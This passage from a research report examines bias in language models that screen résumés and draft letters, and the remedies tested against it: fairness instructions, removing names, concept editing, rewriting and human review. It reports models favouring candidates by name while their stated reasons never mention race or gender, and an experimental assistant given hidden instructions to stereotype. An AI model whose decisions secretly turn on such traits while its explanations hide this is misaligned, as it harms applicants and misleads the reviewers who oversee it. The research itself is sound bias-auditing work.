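| Gemma 3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

No instruction worked best for every model. Mistral's gap was smallest with the stronger warning, but Gemini's was nearly at its largest. The legal reminder almost removed GPT-4o's racial gap but left a gap of 7.9 points in favour of women. Each figure comes from fewer than 250 decisions per group, so a gap of 10 points is uncertain by at least 4 points either way. Some of the differences between instructions could therefore be due to chance.

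The substantial gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. A section of Meta's careers page welcoming people from varied backgrounds might have encouraged this, but gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted that section. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision seemed to help at first. Karvonen and Marks report that it removed the bias, although their detailed results still show GPT-4o favouring Black candidates by about 4 points on average. When they then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps returned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured Black candidates by 5.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the instruction, and Gemini favoured women by up to 14 points.

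The models' written reasons did not show this. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in them, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review them. They also found none when they looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her IT skills from military work were "transferable", but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern tech company. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

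The plain prompt may have hidden bias partly because candidates were accepted too easily. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the plain prompt and only 40% with Meta's details, which left many more borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of candidates with the plain prompt, yet its racial gap was only about 1 point.

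### Instructions on newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used the same résumé data and found similar gaps in newer models. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, mostly without mentioning gender in their reasoning. The effects were 3% to 5%, compared with 6% to 12% in the earlier study, perhaps because asking for reasoning reduces the bias. Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographic factors in its reasoning, more so than the other models.

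Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an anti-bias instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, put 12 men's and 12 women's names on each in turn, and asked the models to score each version from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore names and not to infer gender from them left a gap of 0.14 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02, so the instruction might have removed as much as two-fifths of the gap, but probably not most of it.

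*RupeeBias* (2026), a study of economic guidance for people in India, found that adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the prompt usually reduced the differences between groups but increased them in some models. In the PNAS study of résumé writing and screening, neutral instructions had almost no effect.

An instruction can do serious damage in small models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on invented applicants for jobs and university places, using names to signal race. Their bias score is 0 if applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision regardless of race, and 50 if the model always accepts two of the four races and rejects the other two.

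Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that race and other traits must not influence the decision lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama, by contrast, often accepted nearly everyone. Either outcome produces a bias score near zero, so a tester who looked only at that score would have counted it as a success.

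Some recent models may not need an anti-bias instruction, at least in simple tests. Gao and colleagues used prompts without one and found no significant racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Sonnet 5, Vohra and Ravikiran found no difference between Black and white applicants that remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. However, Gao and colleagues gave the model only the employer's name and the job's title, location and posting date, and Vohra and Ravikiran used short files. Either model might behave differently after reading a page about company culture.

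More precise instructions might work better. Cotta and Maddison (2025) argue in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* that a request to be fair relies on the model's own understanding of bias. Their prompt instead uses an explicit definition of bias in terms of cause and effect. It consistently reduced bias in leading models across several benchmarks, while ordinary fairness instructions did not do so consistently.

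Even so, a lower score may just mean that the model has detected the prompt's topic. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that drawing attention to gender in a prompt can change the measured bias and sometimes reverse it. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), none of the prompting methods worked consistently across demographic groups in Llama 3 8B.

An instruction to be fair takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying. The employer should test it within the full prompt that the live system uses, and check each group's selection rate as well as the gap between groups.

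### Removing names, and the clues that remain

An employer can delete names instead of asking a model to ignore them. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that finds personal information, to replace each name with a placeholder, and the gender gap almost disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the men's and women's files differed only in their names, so removing these made the prompts identical. The experiment confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show that deleting them would be enough with real résumés.

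GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests that contained the placeholder. A plainer label such as "Candidate A", which Rozado used in his experiment on finalists, might prevent these refusals. Employers who remove names should count refusals before and after the change.

Real résumés contain many other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés without names for jobs advertised in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, producing 4,000 versions.

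Gemini 3 Flash could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but it needed several clues to identify gender. Its score for gender, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.47 with the languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four clues.

These clues also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each version with a résumé without them, the gap between the highest and lowest groups' win rates averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually did best, and Indian applicants did worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked lowest. Asking the models to explain each choice slightly increased the average gap in win rates, to 7.2 points, though the effect varied between models.

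The clues were deliberately stereotypical, so these results don't show how much real applicants lose. Some clues may also indicate ability, since a recruiter could reasonably value membership of a robotics club. But in a separate test where only the languages differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

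A candidate's college can also suggest race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni technology group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

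The wording of a résumé can still indicate gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with versions for men and women. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and also in descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each model acted as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

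To separate these effects, the researchers varied the descriptions independently of the names, titles and pronouns in 300 of the résumés. Masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role they tested. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so removing them would leave much of it. The researchers chose the descriptions themselves, but the PNAS study found similar differences in résumés that models wrote without being told to include them.

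Tests with anonymous résumés can also mislead. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing a model to choose between two candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. It attributes this to the answer format and the order of the candidates rather than discrimination. A test that compares equally qualified applicants should therefore let the model declare a tie, as Tan and colleagues did.

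Removing names is still worthwhile when the model doesn't need them. An employer can usually delete hobbies too without losing much useful information, but deleting degrees or languages may remove real qualifications. Concept editing is attractive mainly because it leaves the résumé intact and instead changes how the model processes it.

### How concept editing works

Concept editing changes a model's internal activations while it runs so that a trait such as race no longer sways the output. Fuentes and Mueller moved activations towards "expert" or "beginner" to see whether decisions would change. Karvonen and Marks instead moved every candidate's activations to the same neutral point between two groups. For race, the method has four steps:

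1. Run the model on texts about white candidates and texts about Black candidates, and average the activations for each group. Call these averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract *r*₋ from *r*₊, then divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation. This stops a few highly variable activations from dominating. Rescale the result to a length of 1. It is now a direction, *u*, that runs from the Black average towards the white average.
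3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint: *b* = (⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩) / 2. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results, which gives the position, or projection, along *u*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, change each set of activations, *v*, to *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the two groups' averages have projections of 3 and −1. The midpoint is *b* = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If a new candidate's activations have a projection of 2.6, the edit subtracts 1.6 times *u*, which moves the projection to 1. A candidate at −0.5 would also move to 1, so the model could no longer use this direction to tell the two candidates apart.

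Here is the same edit on activations of just two numbers. If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *v* = (3, 1), then ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The edited activations are:

*v*′ = (3, 1) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28)

Their projection is 2.04 × 0.6 − 0.28 × 0.8 = 1, as intended. The edit changes both numbers but not anything the model represents at right angles to *u*. If information about a candidate's skills partly overlaps with *u*, the edit will remove some of that information too.

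Setting the projection to zero is simpler, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. This makes sense if both groups' projections are far from zero. If they were 43 and 39, for example, the midpoint would be 41, and setting both to 0 would produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every word or part of a word, at every layer of the model, and did the same for gender. They calculated the directions from the short scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, so the edit had to work on résumés, which are very different from those scenarios.

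### The remaining gaps and the cost in ability

The edit greatly reduced the average racial gap in all four open models. This table gives the results with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap favours Black candidates. The last column shows the drop in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Gap before editing | Gap after editing | Points lost on MMLU |
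|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The same directions also reduced Mistral's average gap from 7.6 points to about 1 when a college was the only clue to race. This is good evidence that the edit affects more than the model's response to particular names, and it gives editing a clear advantage over deleting names.

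Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps for race and gender were always below 2.5 points. But each gap is also an average over four instructions, and an employer will normally use only one. With the instruction to check assumptions, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before the edit. The increase could be chance, but employers can't assume that the gap will stay below 2.5 points with their own prompt.

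The edit also changed the share of candidates that some models accepted. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B originally accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. After editing, it accepted 67% of each group. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but removing only the effect of race should have left the rate between 48% and 59%. The edit probably affected something else, perhaps how strict the model was.

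With the plain prompt, acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points. Neither these rates nor MMLU scores show whether the edited model still picks the better-qualified candidates. An employer can test this by removing required qualifications from some résumés, as Roy and colleagues did, and comparing the original and edited models' scores.

The trait can also remain in the activations after the output changes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes experiments that replaced one gender with the other in Llama 2 7B's activations. Before any edit, a probe could identify the original gender 78% of the time. After edits with existing methods, new probes could identify it 89% to 99% of the time, probably because the edits left a trace. The paper's own method lowered this to 63%, but it also reduced how accurately the person's profession could be identified by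 6.7 points.

Those edits pushed activations towards the opposite gender rather than to a midpoint, so the figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's method. But they suggest that an edited model may still contain information about gender that could affect its answers to a different prompt.

### Why an edit can fail when the format changes

Nguyen and Tan had much less success with a different kind of edit. They looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together represent race. For Gemma 2B, they trained a search to find 500 directions within activations of 2,048 numbers. Copying one applicant's values along these directions to another applicant was meant to change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In the best layers, it produced the same decision as the name swap about 85% of the time.

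Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average for all races reduced Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 (57%) in university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 (38%) in hiring. Gemma's overall acceptance rates rose by 5 points in admissions and 2.3 points in hiring. For Llama, the method reduced bias by 32% in admissions but didn't work in hiring.

Editing a race subspace learned from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, but the edit failed when only the format changed. When the admissions profiles were bulleted lists instead of sentences, it reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score also fell, but only because Gemma accepted too few applicants for acceptances to differ much by race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging all of the layer's activations across applicants reduced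 it to 5.1, so little of the improvement came from targeting the race subspace.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **Where the edit happens.** Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Later layers could still pick up race from the unedited name earlier in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which leaves fewer ways around the edit.
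- **How much it changes.** A subspace of 500 directions is about a quarter of Gemma's activations at that point, and probably includes more than race. Deleting 500 random directions also made Gemma reject everyone in both of the original tasks. Karvonen and Marks changed only one direction for race and one for gender in each layer.
- **How the researchers found it.** Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce decisions in one prompt format, so it may have captured features of that format. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over many scenarios.
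- **The models.** Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are much smaller than the models in the other study, which have 12 to 27 billion parameters, and may represent race less consistently.

The two studies also measure different things. Suppose changing the name from white to Black turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections. These changes would cancel out in the gap that Karvonen and Marks measure, leaving it at zero, but all 20 would count toward the bias score that Nguyen and Tan use. The larger reductions that Karvonen and Marks report may therefore partly reflect a less strict measure. To find out, researchers would need to run both edits on the same models and prompts, including bulleted and unbulleted versions, and report both measures.

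So far, the midpoint method has been shown to work only on four open models from 2024 and early 2025. *Biases in the Blind Spot* repeated the measurements of bias but not the edits. *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which finds the individual neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers and changes their activations directly. The paper reports less bias in three widely used models with little loss of performance.

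### Who can edit a model

These edits require access to a model's weights, so although Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, they could edit only the open Gemma and Mistral models. An employer using a closed model would have to rely on its developer to make the edit, then test the edited model's outputs.

An employer with the technical staff can run an open model and edit it directly. They must recalculate the directions for each new model, because each model represents the same concept with different numbers. The open model may also be worse at judging applicants than the closed model it replaces. Before switching, the employer should compare the edited open model with the closed model on the same résumés, with names removed and using the full live prompt. If deleting names and hobbies already brings the closed model's gap close to zero, editing may not be worth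 the trouble.

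## Correcting the output before it is used: rewriting and human review

An employer that can't edit a model can still correct the model's writing or recommendations before anyone uses them. A second model can rewrite a biased letter, or a recruiter can check a shortlist before the employer rejects anyone. These corrections work with closed models because they require only the finished output. They fail if the second model or the recruiter misses the bias, or adds a new fault while removing it.

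Rewriting text to reduce bias is older than today's chatbots. The 2023 survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* describes systems that replaced gendered pronouns with neutral ones, and a 2020 system that reworded sentences to change how much power their verbs convey. It also warns that choosing which outputs to rewrite is a value judgement.

### Rewriting only the sentences at fault

Wan and Chang, who built the LABE benchmark for letters, biographies and professor reviews, propose a method for correcting a document after the model has written it. Their classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal, with about 92% accuracy on test sentences. The model then rewrites only the communal sentences to make them more agentic.

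They compared this selective rewrite with a fairness instruction at the end of the prompt, using 96 prompts for each kind of document. The scores below show how much the level of agency varies between groups, averaged over gender, race and combinations of the two. Zero means no variation.

| Model and document | Original | Fairness instruction | Selective rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | 66 | 30 | 33 |
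| ChatGPT, professor reviews | 43 | 38 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, reference letters | 33 | 39 | 20 |
| Mistral, biographies | 42 | 34 | 26 |
| Mistral, professor reviews | 32 | 74 | 64 |
| Mistral, reference letters | 34 | 86 | 23 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 33 | 86 | 39 |
| Llama 3, professor reviews | 60 | 9 | 73 |
| Llama 3, reference letters | 44 | 34 | 14 |

The instruction made the bias worse in four of the nine cases. Rewriting gave the best result in five cases and reduced bias in all three sets of reference letters, but it made the bias worse in three other cases. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since Llama 3's professor reviews scored 93 before any remedy on the full benchmark but 60 on this smaller sample. The scores are also variances, which exaggerate changes in spread. A rise from 34 to 86 multiplies the score by about 2.5, but means that the groups' levels of agency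 were only about 1.6 times as spread out.

Rewriting can widen a gap between groups because it makes everyone's documents more agentic, but by different amounts. In Mistral's professor reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose from 38% to 51% for Black women and from 42% to 69% for Black men. The difference between the highest and lowest groups grew from 12 percentage points to 17.

The same classifier picks the sentences to rewrite and scores the result, so the agency score is almost guaranteed to rise, though the gap between groups may not shrink. Testing whether readers would see a difference would require another measure.

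The rewrites can also add claims that the original doesn't support. In one of Wan and Chang's examples, a review of an accounting professor called Carmen says that she goes out of her way to make sure everyone keeps up. The rewritten review adds that she does this "by implementing effective teaching strategies". It also keeps the description of her as a Hispanic female professor, which the version written with the fairness instruction left out. Unsupported claims matter more in a reference letter, because the referee has to vouch for them.

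A stricter prompt might help. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) describes a rewriting agent for Dutch policy documents that must make the smallest possible edits and add no new facts, actors, numbers or causal claims. But the agent's answer template already sets the new label to 0, apparently meaning "not biased", so someone still has to check whether that label is correct for the rewritten sentence.

### Agents that review one another

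Another approach is to have one agent criticize a draft and another revise it. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) compared this with remedies that need less computation in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, a separate study from their test with Italian graduates. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Three models answered eight kinds of question about the writer of each sentence, such as which adjectives or jobs fit them and whether to trust them with an important task.

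The researchers tried four set-ups. In the first, the model simply answered. In the second, they prompted it to act as an unbiased analyst and ignore dialect. In the third, it had to reason step by step about whether its judgement rested on what the person said or how they said it. The fourth used three agents: one wrote an answer, one looked for stereotypes and unsupported assumptions, and one rewrote the answer to remove them.

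A judge model scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for African American English:

| Set-up | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to be unbiased | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Reviewing agents | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Step-by-step reasoning made Llama much more biased. It answered that it would trust 14 of the 15 writers of standard English but only two of the 15 writers of African American English, compared with 11 and seven when it answered directly. Claude's gap shrank partly because it began refusing to assign any adjectives or names. Refusing may be right when the agent is asked to judge a stranger from one sentence, but an employer would need to know that it had stopped doing the task.

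The reviewing agents had the smallest gap with every model, although not all of the differences are convincing. Each average should cover 120 answers (eight questions for each of 15 sentences). With that many answers, Claude's gaps of 0.38 and 0.68 could easily differ by chance, while the difference between Llama's 0.51 and 1.95 is far too large for that. Ullasci and colleagues credit the critic for the improvement, but they didn't test revising the answer without one, so a second attempt might have been enough.

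These questions also suit a critic unusually well, because calling someone lazy on the basis of one sentence is an unsupported assumption that a careful reader can spot in a single answer. A letter that is slightly less enthusiastic about Sarah than it would have been about Daniel contains no such error, and a critic that reads only Sarah's letter has nothing to compare it with.

### Islam's test of rewriting in pairs

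Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, gave the rewriter that comparison. The texts were messages about climate change that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for particular audiences. Each of 660 pairs had one message for men and one for women, with the same topic, position and region. For age, Islam used 330 sets of four messages, with each message in a set written for a different age group. Each set gave six pairs, for a total of 1,980 age comparisons.

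Islam measured the difference within each pair in two ways. One was an index calculated from the words in each message:

P = A + C + 0.1 · I

*A* measures agentic wording, *C* measures how certain or hedged the message is, and *I* measures how much it uses commands. The gap is the absolute difference between the two messages' values of *P*. For the other measure, judge models rated from 0 to 3 how much the messages differed in each of assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, and Islam averaged the four ratings.

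Islam first tried three methods that aimed only to close the index gap. The simplest changed individual words by fixed rules. It cut the average gender gap in the index by 57%, from 0.727 to 0.309, and the average age gap from 0.744 to 0.298. But the judge models rated the messages as more different than before. One judge's average rating rose from 1.047 to 1.162 for gender and from 1.078 to 1.202 for age.

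The same thing happened when a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, rewrote the messages, and when Islam kept only the rewrites that passed checks on the index and on how much of the original wording survived. Two other judges agreed about the direction. These are the changes in rated difference for the gender pairs, where a positive number means that the messages became less alike:

| Method | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemma 4 31B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
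|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | +0.115 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| Qwen, all rewrites | +0.104 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Qwen, filtered rewrites | +0.035 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

Part of the reason may be that the index is a sum. Suppose one message scores 0.9 for agency and 0.3 for certainty, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and neither contains commands. Both have an index of 1.2, so the gap is zero, but a reader would notice that one is assertive but hesitant and the other is passive but certain. The index also leaves out warmth, which was higher in the messages for women and rose with the age of the audience.

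Islam then tried to reduce the rated differences directly. Qwen proposed a rewrite of each message in a pair, and DeepSeek was the selection judge. An edit was eligible only if DeepSeek rated the edited pair as more alike than the original, the index gap did not grow by more than 0.1, and the new text kept enough of the original's words and length. If no edit qualified, the original pair stayed in the results. Gemma, which had not been used in any of these steps, then rated the final pairs without information about who the messages were for or which ones had changed.

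The results depended on which messages the system was allowed to edit:

- **Always editing the message with the lower index** reduced Gemma's average rating by 0.009 for gender, which could be chance, and by 0.018 for age.
- **Trying each message and keeping at most one edit** reduced the ratings by 0.022 and 0.026.
- **Editing both messages together** reduced them by 0.027 and 0.030.

These effects are tiny on a scale from 0 to 3. A fall of 0.022 is what would happen if one of the four ratings dropped by a single point in one out of every 12 pairs. Most pairs did not change, but the effect is small even among those that did. The second method edited 37% of gender pairs, so its average effect on an edited pair was about 0.06. Its advantage over the first method came mostly from editing more pairs rather than from choosing the better message to edit.

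The edits also risked changing what the messages meant. Automatic checks flagged possible content changes in 24% of all gender pairs under the second method, or about two-thirds of the pairs it edited. In Islam's paper, these flags count as warnings rather than confirmed errors, but at least one accepted rewrite addressed a different age group and changed a recommendation. In a check on 160 pairs, one person's ratings agreed only weakly to modestly with the models' ratings (correlations of 0.21 to 0.35), so it's unclear whether readers would notice any improvement.

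### Why the judge that selects an edit can't certify it

If a system keeps an edit only when a judge prefers it, that judge's scores will improve even if the edits are worthless.

Suppose that an edit makes no real difference, but the judge's rating of each version includes an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The edited version will look better about half the time by luck. Among those accepted edits, the judge will report an average improvement of:

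2 × 0.1 / √π ≈ 0.11

The other half of the pairs keep their original text and show no change, so the average improvement across all pairs is about 0.056. That is roughly twice the largest average effect Gemma found on the same scale, even though there was no real improvement. Rescoring with the same judge won't reveal the problem if its errors are consistent, such as higher scores for certain phrases. A second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's would report an average change of zero.

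The judge that selects an edit must not also be the one that confirms that it worked, whether that judge is a classifier that flags sentences or a model that compares whole letters. The second judge also needs to come from a different model family, since two judges with the same quirks would favor the same worthless edits.

Independent judges can still give different estimates of an effect's size. In a separate run of the method that always edits the lower-index message, Gemma's gender ratings showed an uncertain reduction of 0.010, while Olmo's showed a clear one of 0.028. Olmo's ratings were also generally higher, by up to 0.78 points. If a company used Gemma before a remedy and Olmo afterwards, that difference would obscure any effect of the remedy. The same judge has to rate the original and the edited text with the same prompt, and the average has to include the cases that the system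 left unchanged.

Someone also has to check the facts, because two letters can become more alike by both becoming less accurate. Drafting letters with a neutral placeholder and adding the name and pronouns afterwards might be a simpler way to avoid the problem, though none of these studies tested it.

### How far people follow biased advice

Many employers rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington cites a survey in which four in five organizations with AI hiring tools said a person always checks before they reject an applicant. Researchers there tested whether this kind of review removes bias.

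Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people online in the US to choose job candidates, and analysed the choices of 528 participants. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had no advice in the first round. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set.

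Some recommendations were neutral and some were severely biased, which meant that they included only white candidates or only non-white ones. The moderately biased ones copied the racial gaps that the researchers had measured in three embedding models, or reversed them. With three places to fill from four qualified people, each participant had to favour one group. The table shows the estimated chance that they picked more white candidates than non-white ones:

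| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices didn't differ significantly from the recommendations. When it was severe, they resisted a little but still followed the advice about 85% to 91% of the time.

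The experiment may overstate how much advice sways a reviewer. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants had to break the tie somehow and could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. They were also not working for a real employer. On the other hand, Wilson and colleagues left out the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so the results come from people who were paying attention, which busy recruiters may not always do.

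Doubting the advice only partly protected people from its bias. When severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4%. When the bias was reversed, their choices changed by 49%. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people look for the kind of discrimination they already know about. Many recent models favour women or Black candidates in hiring tests, so reviewers could easily miss their bias.

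The researchers also asked some participants to take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to look for associations between race and social status. According to the university, bias dropped by 13% among people who took the test first. The paper describes this only as a trend, because none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. The drop was in how closely people's choices matched stereotypes about jobs, and it doesn't show that people became less likely to follow the recommendations. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

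Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. New York City's hiring law has a related weakness, because an employer whose recruiters have the final say may not need an audit, even if they nearly always agree with the tool.

### What people take from a model's text

People who write with a model have more control than people who choose from a shortlist it produces, because they can reject any word, but they can still absorb the model's bias or add their own.

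Baumler and Daumé (2024; published 2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied this with a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. They analysed 2,865 short stories by 414 people, 340 with suggestions and 74 without. Each story began with a given opening, such as a visit to the doctor or a new president's first 100 days. For each story, the researchers set the keyboard either to follow stereotypes, such as by suggesting "he" for the president, or to go against them.

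In some situations, suggestions that went against stereotypes led people to write significantly more stories that did the same. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stereotypical stories remained more common in every situation. Baumler and Daumé see this as an upper limit on what changing the model can achieve, because a real keyboard's suggestions wouldn't go against stereotypes so consistently. The limit applies to one-word suggestions, though, and a model that drafts whole paragraphs might have more influence.

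People seem to have resisted the keyboard's suggestions more than the hiring advice, probably because they already had a picture of a president in mind but had little reason to prefer any of the equally qualified candidates. A company that makes its writing assistant less stereotyped should therefore test what its staff write with it, as well as what the assistant suggests.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, studied longer text and found that a biased assistant can make people's writing more biased. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a graduate described in a short biography. The graduate was either a man or a woman, and the two versions of the biography differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a model instructed to ignore gender stereotypes, and some used the same model with hidden instructions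 to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. All the students wrote the final text themselves.

The researchers used Wan and Chang's classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences:

| | About men | About women | Gap | Plans with a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

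The biased assistant made plans about women less agentic but hardly changed plans about men. The gap was smaller than the 0.343 the biased model produced when it wrote alone, so students filtered out some, but not most, of the bias. None of the 83 students who used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual. Students with the biased assistant reported slightly less influence from it than students with the neutral one did.

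The contrast between the two assistants is clear, but the comparison with students who wrote alone is less certain because there were only about 20 plans for each gender in each condition. The gap was 0.125 larger with the biased assistant than with no assistant, with a rough 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.27. The evidence is stronger for plans about women alone, where the fall in agency was statistically significant.

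Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce the stereotypes people would otherwise use. But the difference between 0.117 and 0.032 could be due to chance, and it came mainly from less agentic plans about men. The experiment also doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary assistant passes on, since the researchers had told theirs to stereotype.

An earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no such transfer when students used a model to help review each other's work in German. Hossain and colleagues think this is because the model's suggestions contained no measurable gender bias. The earlier result is therefore favorable to that assistant, but it isn't evidence that people remove bias when it is there.

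### When a reviewer is a safeguard

A reviewer can reduce bias only by sometimes reaching a different decision from the agent. Suppose that an agent recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and that a reviewer judging alone would accept half of each. If the reviewer follows the agent in a share *f* of cases and judges alone in the rest, the acceptance rates in percent are:

men: 50 + 10*f*

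women: 50 − 10*f*

If the reviewer follows the agent 90% of the time, the rates are 59% and 41%, and women's impact ratio is 0.69, barely above the agent's 0.67. To reach the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, the reviewer would have to judge independently in about 44% of cases.

The easiest way to get independent judgements is to have reviewers record their own choice before they see the agent's. Participants in the Washington experiment chose fairly evenly when they had no advice. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with invented résumés showed that real recruiters may not, so an employer has to measure the reviewers' decisions by group as well. Reading every application without help would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so a compromise is to have reviewers record independent choices for a random sample.

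The sample that human reviewers check must include candidates the agent rejected. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can remove people from it but has no chance to reinstate a qualified woman the agent left out.

Reviewers are more useful when there is a fact to check. A referee will probably notice if a draft letter invents a promotion, and may notice if it leaves out an award, but is unlikely to notice that the letter would have used more agentic language for a man. Showing the referee the version written for a man as well would help, and so would giving someone in the company the totals for each group.

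An employer can test its own reviewers with the Washington design by giving them practice applications of equal quality, with recommendations that favour one group in some rounds and another group in others, and comparing their choices between rounds. If the reviewers' choices follow the recommendations, the employer can't rely on review to remove bias and has to reduce it in the agent.

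## Retraining the model, and whether any remedy carries over to other tasks

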